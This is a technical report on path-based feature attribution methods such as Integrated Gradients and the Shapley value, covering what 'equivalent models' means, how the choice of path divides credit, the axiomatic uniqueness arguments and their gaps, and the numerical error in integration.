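# Path-Based and Iterative Feature Attribution: Do Equivalent Models Get the Same Explanation?

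## Feature attribution and the meanings of "equivalent model"

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides the output among the features according to how much each contributed. The features of an image classifier are pixels, and researchers usually draw the attribution as a heat map over the picture. For a model that scores loan applications, the features are things like income and existing debt, and an attribution might be +0.3 for income and −0.1 for debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from "explanation", which also covers rules, examples and counterfactuals, and from causal analysis, which deals with the effect of an outside intervention on a feature.

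Path-based methods compute the split by adding up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input. The best known, Integrated Gradients (IG), uses a straight path. IG has many variants. Some blur the image step by step, some steer the path around regions of steep gradient, and some average over many reference inputs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) added another in November.

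Several models could often have made the same decision equally well, yet people who receive an attribution tend to take it as a fact about the decision. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) describes a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. The attribution ranks prior convictions highest, at 38%, for a collection of decision trees, but ranks age highest, at 42%, for a logistic regression. These are SHAP values, which belong to a related family of methods, but the difficulty is the same. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models.

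This report concerns cases where the attribution method stays fixed and an "equivalent" model replaces the original. These are easy to confuse with cases where different methods disagree about the same model. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, for example, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four attribution methods to one neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. Plain gradients ranked a family-history score first. SHAP ranked glucose first and counted body mass index against the diagnosis, while IG counted body mass index in its favour. When the model changes instead, whether the attribution should stay the same depends heavily on what "equivalent" means, and the word has at least five meanings in this literature.

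### Why the gradient alone fails

In this report, a model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers and returns one number. A classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand numbers, so the user picks one to explain, usually the score of the predicted class. The gradient of $f$ at an input $x$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes and the other features stay fixed.

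In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ at every input, and the product $w_ix_i$ is a sensible measure of what the feature added to the output. Practitioners have long inspected these products when debugging linear models. Multiplying the gradient by the input is the obvious extension to neural networks.

It breaks because neural networks bend. The commonest source of bends is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input and one such unit:

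$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and is flat at 1 above it. Suppose the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and since there is only one feature, that feature must deserve all the credit. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so the gradient method gives it none.

This flattening, called saturation, is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the score that the Inception image classifier gave to the winning class. The score flattened for all thirty, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out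 those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradient had singled out pixels that the classification did not need.

### Baselines, paths and Integrated Gradients

To fix this, the method measures the slope along the whole climb from 0 to 1, not just at the top. It therefore needs a starting point, called the baseline and written $x'$, which is the reference input it compares with the actual input $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero. For vision models this is a black image, and for text models it is a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code.

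It also requires a route. A path is a continuous, piecewise smooth curve $\gamma(t)$ that starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and arrives at the input when $t = 1$. A path method then assigns to feature $i$ the amount

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}(t)\,dt .$$

The first factor is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at the current point on the path. The second is the rate at which feature $i$ changes at that point. Their product is the rate at which the change in feature $i$ changes the output, and the integral adds this up along the path.

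Integrated Gradients takes the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. Every feature then moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, which comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt .$$

IG multiplies the change in a feature's value by the model's average slope with respect to that feature along the path. For the one-unit network above, the slope is 1 during the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 during the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the network's output.

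With more than one feature, the baseline can affect how the attribution is divided among them. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where two baselines give different splits, each correct for its own baseline. From the baseline (0, 0), the slope with respect to each feature is the current value of the other, which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each feature gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1.

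Some baselines are plainly bad. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the hypothetical example of a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar is zero. With a baseline of all zeros, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for blood sugar, so the method gives no importance to a reading that would be fatal. A comparison of two models must use the same baseline and the same path for both, because otherwise the attributions can differ even when the two models are the same file.

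A three-line proof shows that path methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_i A_i^{\gamma} &= \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}(t)\,dt \\
&= \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}\,f\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,dt \\
&= f(x) - f(x')
\end{aligned}
$$

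The first line swaps the sum and the integral, the second is the chain rule, and the third is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The argument doesn't depend on the path being straight, so it holds for any path, but every part of the path must have equal weight. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) considers versions that weight some parts more heavily than others and notes that completeness then generally fails.

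Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. So if two models' outputs match at both the input and the baseline, their attributions always have the same sum and can differ only in how much of it each feature receives.

The textbook theorem behind the last step assumes a function with a continuous gradient everywhere, and *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) objects that networks with ReLUs do not have one. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. This is usually enough, because a path usually crosses a kink at a single point, which adds nothing to the integral. But a path can also run along a kink, so the function must be differentiable almost everywhere on the path itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated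 Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). This function is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane, because its kink is the line $x_1 = x_2$, which has zero area. The straight path from baseline to input lies entirely on that line, so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the path and IG is undefined.

The formula comes from economics. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, studied the value of participating in a game with so many players that no single one matters, and they published a book on the subject in 1974. According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), Billera, Heath and Raanan first put the theory to practical use in 1978, to set telephone rates; Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) identify the telephones as Cornell University's. The rates had to be fair and, in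 the words of *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, "must cover all costs", a requirement that corresponds to completeness in feature attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the method to deep networks in their 2016 paper and presented axioms for it in their 2017 paper.

### Five meanings of "equivalent"

In the strictest sense, two models are equivalent if they give equal outputs on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues call such models functionally equivalent. For example, the one-unit network above and the instruction "return $x$ or 1, whichever is smaller" use different steps but give the same answer for every $x$. The 2017 paper's implementation invariance axiom requires such models to receive identical attributions. The motive is practical, since a network often has more parameters than its function needs. Two training runs can therefore end at different parameters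 and still compute the same function, and it would be odd for the attributions to depend on which run someone kept.

A slightly looser meaning allows the two models to use different encodings. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, then built a second one for the same digits with pixels from −1 to 0. A unit in the first layer of the original computes $w \cdot x + b$. The new encoding adds a constant vector $m$ to every image (here −1 in each pixel), and the second network compensates by using the bias $b - w \cdot m$:

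$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

All later layers therefore receive the same numbers as before, and the two networks classify every digit identically when each gets its own encoding. They are not functionally equivalent, because the same raw numbers fed to both would produce different outputs.

Outputs can have different encodings too. One model might output a probability and another the log-odds, and each can be computed from the other. Completeness alone rules out identical attributions for the two models, because a rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves a total of 0.4 to divide among the features, while the same rise in log-odds leaves about 2.2.

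The next meaning is agreement on the data, which requires equal outputs only on inputs that occur in practice. If medical records list each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, one model might use the first column and another the second. They agree on every genuine record but differ on an artificial record in which the two columns contradict each other. Thackshanaramana similarly defines "prediction equivalence" as $M_1(x) = M_2(x)$ for all $x$ in a given dataset, but the outputs in that definition are yes-or-no labels, and equal labels are a much weaker condition than equal scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labelled "high risk", but if the baseline output is zero, IG distributes a total of 0.51 in one model and 0.99 in the other.

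The fourth meaning is that the two models' outputs stay within a small distance of each other everywhere. A typical case is a network and a compressed copy with rounded weights, whose outputs might never differ by more than 0.01 over the permitted range of inputs. In software verification, *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) defines this precisely as approximate equivalence (the distance between the outputs is always below some $\epsilon$), and distinguishes it from strict equality and from a version that only requires the same winning class.

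Such a guarantee is hard to obtain. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving approximate equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Most people would instead compare the networks on a sample of inputs, which establishes agreement only on that sample.

The loosest meaning is equal accuracy. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose accuracy or loss lies within a small tolerance of the best one. (The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.) *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) writes it as

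$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\mathrm{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon \},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $L$ is the loss on a random data point $Z$, and $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model that serves as the benchmark.

Two models in the near-optimal set can differ on many individual cases. If two models each correctly diagnose 950 out of 1,000 patients as "ill" or "healthy" but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 100 patients. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate three things that people tend to lump together: how many near-optimal models there are, how often these models predict differently, and how often they make the same prediction based on different features. Only the last is directly about attribution. The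 simplest way to get two models in the set is to train one network twice from different random starting weights, and researchers have measured disagreement between such pairs.

The five meanings run roughly from strict to loose, but a stricter one does not always imply a looser one. For example, agreement on the data and closeness everywhere do not imply each other, because models that agree on the data can differ greatly elsewhere, and models that are close everywhere can differ slightly on every data point.

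Researchers also disagree about which of these equivalences an attribution *should* respect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan hold that only the function matters, because attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, however the model is implemented. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to ignore how a model behaves away from realistic data, so that models which behave alike on the data get similar explanations. They also want explanations to change when the internal mechanism changes. Taken literally, the second demand conflicts with implementation invariance, because two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms. The first demand is especially hard for path methods to meet, because they evaluate the model at points between the baseline and the input, such as a photograph faded most of the way to black, and many of those points don't resemble anything in the data.

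### What it means for attributions to converge

"Converge" causes similar trouble, because it can refer to three separate processes.

A computer usually cannot evaluate the integral in IG exactly, so it averages the gradient at a finite number of points along the line. In the numerical sense, "convergence" means that the result settles as the number of points grows. With three evenly spaced steps on the one-unit network, the points are 2/3, 4/3 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, so the computed attribution is 2/3 instead of the true value of 1. It is about 0.91 with 11 steps and about 0.99 with 101. Completeness provides a check, because the true total can be found by evaluating the model at the input and at the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses "convergence" in this sense and advises using more points if the computed sum is far off.

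Some attribution methods work in rounds. *Greedy PIG* (2023) runs integrated gradients (IG), selects the features with the highest attributions, fixes them at their final values, and runs IG again with only the remaining features moving along the path. Other methods build the path itself step by step. Such methods have converged when further rounds would not change their answer, whether or not each round computed its integrals accurately.

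In the third, the attributions of different models approach each other as something else changes, for instance as the models' outputs get closer or the training set grows. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) mean this in *Can we Agree?* when they report that explanations from models in a Rashomon set "gradually converged" with larger samples.

Whether "equivalent models converge to the same attribution" depends on which kind of equivalence and which kind of convergence are meant. Two programs for the one-unit network, each run with three steps, both return 2/3, even though neither sum has converged. For two separately trained networks, a thousand extra steps may bring each sum very close to its own integral, but the integrals are of different functions, and adding steps can't remove the difference between them. With a method that searches for its path, even a very small difference between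 two models' gradients may change an early choice of direction, and the search can then converge for both models but on different paths.

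## How the choice of path divides credit between features

Every path from baseline to input distributes the same total, but different paths divide it differently. The product $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, which IG splits equally between baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), shows how far the division can move. On a general path $\gamma$, the two features get

$$A_1 = \int_{\gamma} x_2\,dx_1 , \qquad A_2 = \int_{\gamma} x_1\,dx_2 .$$

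The path is a curve across the unit square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. As Lerma and Lucas point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, the first feature gets the area under the curve and the second gets the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so IG splits the credit equally. The curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ lies below the diagonal and gives 1/3 to the first feature and 2/3 to the second. If a path raises $x_1$ to 1 before $x_2$ moves, it runs along the bottom of the square and up the right-hand side, with no area beneath it, so the second feature gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the first feature gets it all. In both cases, the credit goes to the feature that moves last because the output stays at 0 until then.

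Each of these paths is monotone, meaning that every feature moves from its baseline value to its final value without turning back. Without that restriction, there is no limit to how unevenly a path can split the credit. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, consider paths that run clockwise round the edge of the square $n$ times before taking the diagonal. Each lap adds 1 to the first feature's attribution and subtracts 1 from the second's, so the result is $(1/2 + n,\ 1/2 - n)$. The attributions still add up to 1, but after 100 laps they are 100.5 and −99.5.

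### Interactions and the area between two paths

The choice of path doesn't affect the attributions for additive models, such as linear regression. If $f(x_1, x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, the slope with respect to the first feature depends only on that feature, so its attribution is $f_1$ at the input minus $f_1$ at the baseline on any path.

The trouble comes from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, make this exact with Stokes' theorem, which converts the difference between integrals along two curves into an integral over the surface between them. Suppose there are two features and two monotone paths with the same endpoints, one above the other, with both features increasing. Then

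$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \iint_{\text{between}} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\;dx_1\,dx_2 .$$

The mixed partial derivative inside the integral is the rate at which the slope for feature 1 changes as feature 2 rises, so it measures the interaction between the features at each point. Integrating it over the region between the paths gives the credit that feature 1 gains from taking the upper path. Completeness means that feature 2 loses the same amount. For $x_1x_2$, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the formula reduces to the area between the paths.

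### The Shapley value as an average over paths

The main rival to IG comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a team's winnings among its members. For attribution, line the features up in some order and switch them one at a time from their baseline values to their input values. Credit each feature with the change in output when it switches. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all $n!$ possible orders:

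$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\,v\big(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big].$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. (Other versions of the Shapley value treat absent features differently. This one, baseline Shapley, is the natural partner to IG because both start from a single baseline.)

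The formula is a path calculation, even though it contains no gradients. If the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box, each order of the features traces a route along the box's edges. Only one feature changes along each edge, so the path integral gives that feature the whole change in output. The Shapley value is therefore the average of $n!$ path methods, which is impractical to compute for an image. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so even a single order would take 10,000 evaluations of the network. In practice, people sample the orders.

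For $x_1x_2$, the two edge paths give attributions of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which average to (1/2, 1/2), the same as IG. By the Stokes formula, they match because the edge paths enclose equal areas on opposite sides of the straight line. When the interaction has constant strength, a feature therefore gains as much credit on one edge path as it loses on the other, relative to the straight line. Ward and colleagues prove that averaging over the edge paths and IG agree for any sum of single-feature functions and two-feature products, however many features there are.

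Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, extend this to products of any number of different features, such as $x_1x_2x_3$. Their proof compares weights. When IG integrates along the straight line, a group of $k$ other features enters with weight

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{k}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}\,d\alpha = \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!},$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the fraction of orders in which those $k$ features, and no others, come before feature $i$.

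### Where the two methods disagree

The cancellation fails when the interaction is stronger on one side of the line. For $x_1x_2^2$, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the mixed derivative is $2x_2$, which integrates to 2/3 above the line and 1/3 below it. The first feature gets 0 on the lower edge path, 1 on the upper edge path and 1/3 on the straight line, which is its IG attribution. Its Shapley value is 1/2.

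This is a case of a general rule. Suppose the model is a product of powers, $(x_1 - x'_1)^{m_1}\cdots(x_n - x'_n)^{m_n}$. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line, every factor $x_j - x'_j$ has reached $t$ times its final size. The slope for feature $i$, multiplied by the distance the feature travels, is therefore $m_i\,t^{M-1}$ times the final output, where $M = m_1 + \dots + m_n$. The integral of $t^{M-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/M$, so IG credits feature $i$ with the share

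$$\frac{m_i}{m_1 + \dots + m_n}.$$

The Shapley value gives equal shares to all the features that appear in the product, whatever their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare it with IG on $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$, at an input where both features are 2 above their baselines and the output is $2^{101}$. IG gives 100/101 of the output to the first feature, which they find equitable, and the Shapley value gives it half, which they find naive. IG's split seems fair if the question is how many times each feature's difference from its baseline appears in the multiplication. But the output falls to zero if *either* feature returns to its baseline, so someone who wants to know which features the output needs to be nonzero has a reason to prefer equal shares.

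The methods differ more sharply on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues use the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, the first feature is always the smaller, so the output depends only on it and IG gives (1, 0). Paths along the edges switch one feature at a time. The first switch leaves the minimum at 0, so whichever feature switches second gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues generally favour IG, but say that here it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

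The example also exposes a weakness of IG, since a small change in the input can move all the credit from one feature to the other. At (1, 1.01), IG still gives all the credit to the first feature. At (1, 0.99), the second feature is the smaller one, and the attribution becomes (0, 0.99). The Shapley value changes only from 0.5 to 0.495 for each feature. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU or max units, the change in IG's attributions can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in input.

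IG's attributions also depend on how the data is recorded. Suppose an analyst replaces $x_2$ by its square root $z$ and rewrites the model $x_1x_2$ as $x_1z^2$. Every prediction stays the same, but IG now gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $z$ instead of 1/2 to each feature, because a straight line in the new coordinates is the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ in the old ones. The Shapley value stays at 1/2 each because it evaluates the model only at the corners of the box, which are the same points in either coordinate system. Ward and colleagues count this as an advantage of the Shapley value.

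They still recommend the straight line, because the corners of the box combine feature values that may never occur together, and a model's output there can be close to arbitrary. In one experiment, they drew 600 points from two clusters along the diagonal of a square and trained an ensemble of decision trees on them. The Shapley value and a version of IG adapted to trees both credited the two features almost equally. They then retrained the ensemble with 25 extra points scattered over the whole square. Credit shifted towards the first feature under both methods, but more under the Shapley value.

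Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo instead recommended the Shapley value, because it also works for tree models, which have no useful gradients. They fitted ReLU networks to simulated data from two known formulas and found the differences between the methods "not excessively big". Neither experiment settles much, because one has two features and the other has artificial data with at most eight, while a photograph allows far more strange combinations of feature values.

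### The claim that only one method is right

Different paths can give different answers, but Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that one path is correct. They started from axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable attribution should have, and tried to show that only IG has them all.

Linearity requires that if a model is $a$ times $f$ plus $b$ times $g$, its attributions should be $a$ times those of $f$ plus $b$ times those of $g$. This is attractive for ensembles, where the final score is a weighted average of several models' scores. The dummy axiom, which is harder to dispute, requires that a feature the function doesn't depend on gets zero. The argument also assumes completeness and implementation invariance. According to the 2017 paper, path methods are the only methods that satisfy these four axioms. For proof, it cites a theorem on sharing the costs of a joint project that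 Eric Friedman published in 2004.

Symmetry can help choose among the paths. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in $x_1x_2$ or $x_1 + x_2$. If two symmetric features also have equal baseline values and equal input values, they should get equal attributions. If one of two such features runs ahead of the other along part of a path, we can construct a function that behaves like their product on that stretch and is constant before and after it. This function is symmetric in the two features, but the lagging feature has the larger slope throughout the stretch and gets more credit. So any path that separates matching features violates symmetry for some function. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that IG is the unique symmetry-preserving path method, but conceded that the Shapley value also passes every test if averages over several paths are allowed.

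Both steps turned out to have gaps. Lerma and Lucas found the one in the symmetry step. The axiom applies only when two features start equal *and* finish equal. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3) it imposes nothing, and the path can bend freely. They constructed a path with a bend whose size depends on how much the two features' values differ, so that it straightens out exactly when the axiom applies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a neater one:

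$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

On a path to the input (1, 3) where the first feature equals $t$ and the second equals $3t^9$, the second feature hardly changes until near the end. For the function $x_1x_2$, this path gives the features attributions of 0.3 and 2.7, whereas the straight line gives 1.5 each.

Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it. Serial cost sharing, a rule economists have long used, provides a less contrived one. Ward and colleagues describe it as a path on which all features advance at the same speed and each stops when it reaches its final value. On the way to (1, 3), this path follows the diagonal to (1, 1) and then goes straight up, so for the function $x_1x_2$ it assigns 0.5 to $x_1$ and 2.5 to $x_2$. Features that start and finish equal stay equal along the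 path, so it also preserves symmetry. Strengthening the axiom to cover features with different values still doesn't single out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that a path can satisfy the stronger version and still leave the straight line for one mirror-image pair of inputs.

### Friedman's missing assumption

The gap in the first step took longer to find. Friedman's theorem is about cost sharing, where each participant demands some quantity of a service, the function gives the total cost, and the attributions are the participants' shares. The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, greater demand never lowers it, and no participant's share is negative. Friedman proved that, under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods.

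Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that neural networks don't meet the conditions. A classifier's score for "cat" can fall as a pixel brightens, and attributions have to be negative sometimes if they are to add up. So the theorem doesn't carry over, and the 2017 claim, read as a claim about monotone paths, is false. Their counterexample uses $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and takes a detour:

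$$(0,0) \to (0,1) \to (1,1) \to (1,0).$$

On the first leg, $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ is 0, and the output doesn't change. On the second, $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1, and the first feature gets an attribution of 1. On the third, $x_2$ falls back to 0 while $x_1$ is 1, and the second feature gets −1. The total attributions are (1, −1). The output and the second feature are both 0 at each end of the path, so this explanation is bizarre, but it satisfies all four axioms. No average of monotone paths can produce it, because the second feature never changes on a monotone path and its attribution is therefore zero.

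The claim might still hold if "path methods" includes paths that double back, as the detour does, but nobody had proved that version either. Lundstrom and colleagues leave it open and add that it would need a limit on the length of the paths. Without a limit, an average could include ever longer loops around the square, and if the weights shrink no faster than the loops grow, the sum may not converge.

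They fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no feature may receive a negative attribution. This rules out the detour, since $x_1x_2$ never decreases as either feature rises within the unit square. With this axiom added to completeness, linearity and dummy, averages of monotone path methods are again the only methods that satisfy all the axioms.

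The proof restores Friedman's conditions by adding a linear function $c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$ to a smooth model. The function is steep enough that the sum never decreases, and non-decreasing positivity then ensures that the attributions are non-negative, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. Linearity allows the attributions of the linear part, which are the same on every path, to be subtracted afterwards. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along kinks.

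### What it takes to single out Integrated Gradients

The repaired theorem allows many methods, including IG, the Shapley value, and any weighted average of the two. For $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, the allowed methods can produce every split from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add stronger axioms to narrow the choice to one method, and the 2025 version of their paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* gives four ways to single out IG.

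| Distinctive axiom | What else the proof needs | Models covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetry | A single monotone path; affine scale invariance | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy; for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity or a version of the main axiom that doesn't rely on derivatives | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
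| The monomial rule | Continuity under Taylor approximation | Smooth models only |

("Smooth" here means analytic, i.e. equal to a power series near every point.)

The symmetry route repairs the 2017 argument by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the attributions. Rescaling turns the input (1, 3) into (1, 1), where symmetry applies and forces the path to be straight. The serial path and the bent paths fail because their shape depends on the units. But the theorem also assumes a single path. The Shapley value averages over paths and satisfies both symmetry and scale invariance, so only the single-path assumption excludes it.

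The proportionality axiom gives a substantive reason to exclude the Shapley value. It requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (1, 3), where the output is 64, IG gives 16 and 48, in the ratio 1 to 3, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. IG's answer looks right if the features are dollars that two people put into the same fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom makes more sense for investors than for the inputs of a machine-learning model, which are seldom interchangeable in this way.

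Symmetric monotonicity is more technical but perhaps more persuasive. It compares attributions per unit of change in a feature. If the slope of one model with respect to feature $i$ never exceeds the slope of another model with respect to feature $j$, anywhere in the box, then feature $i$'s attribution per unit must not exceed feature $j$'s. (A feature that doesn't change gets zero.) For example, the slope of $x_1x_2^2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, and so is the slope of $x_2^3/3$ with respect to $x_2$. Since the slopes are equal everywhere, the two features must get equal attributions for the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second function depends on $x_2$ alone, so dummy and completeness fix its attribution to $x_2$ at 1/3. The first feature of $x_1x_2^2$ must therefore also get 1/3, which is what IG gives it and the Shapley value does not. Repeating this step for other products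 yields the whole monomial rule.

The fourth route simply assumes that rule, and anyone who prefers equal shares for $x_1x_2^2$ will reject it at the start.

The mathematics is now sound, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use IG, because each theorem replaces the choice of method with a choice of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and note that economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property. Ward and colleagues are blunter and consider the uniqueness claims irrelevant to most applications.

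### Two analysts and one model

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of a path from the division of credit along it. They prove that once the path is fixed, the path integral is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies their axioms, provided the models considered are varied enough. The axioms include completeness, linearity and dummy. They also require that the speed of travel along the path make no difference, and that a feature's credit depend only on its own contributions to the change in output along the way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues take their own path from a generative model that gradually turns random noise into realistic images, and they don't claim that it is better than the alternatives in general.

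*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) notes that the path determines which regions of the model contribute to the explanation. Two analysts using the same model, baseline and input can therefore disagree without either having made an error. This happens with the forecasts that US banks produce for stress tests and loan-loss accounting, which *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) examines. When a forecast changes between runs, analysts often replace the old inputs with the new ones one at a time and record the effect of each, which is the same as following the edges of the box in some order. Every order accounts for the whole change, but the amount credited to each input depends on the order.

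Suppose a bank forecasts its losses as the default rate times the loan balance. Between two runs, the default rate goes from 2% to 3% and the balance from $100 million to $150 million, so the forecast rises from $2 million to $4.5 million. An analyst who updates the default rate first attributes $1 million of the increase to the rate and $1.5 million to the balance. A colleague who updates the balance first attributes $1.5 million to the rate and $1 million to the balance, so they disagree about the main cause. IG and the Shapley value would both attribute $1.25 million to each feature, but they agree only because this model is a simple product. For reasons like this, Sarpong and Commey include the path among five choices they want every study to report alongside its attributions.

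## Numerical error and the number of integration steps

Two analysts who agree on the model, the baseline and the path can still report different attributions, because software replaces the integral with a finite sum. It evaluates the gradient at $m$ points along the path and takes a weighted average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t_k(x - x')\big), \qquad \sum_{k} w_k = 1 .$$

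A quadrature rule specifies the points $t_k$ and the weights $w_k$. The simplest rules divide the path into $m$ equal steps and give each the weight $1/m$. The right-hand rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues use, takes the gradient at the end of each step, the left-hand rule at the start, and the midpoint rule in the middle. The trapezoid rule averages the left-hand and right-hand results, so it needs $m + 1$ points. Gauss–Legendre quadrature drops the equal spacing and sets both the points and the weights so that $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. Its two-point version samples the path 21% and 79% of the way along, with equal weights.

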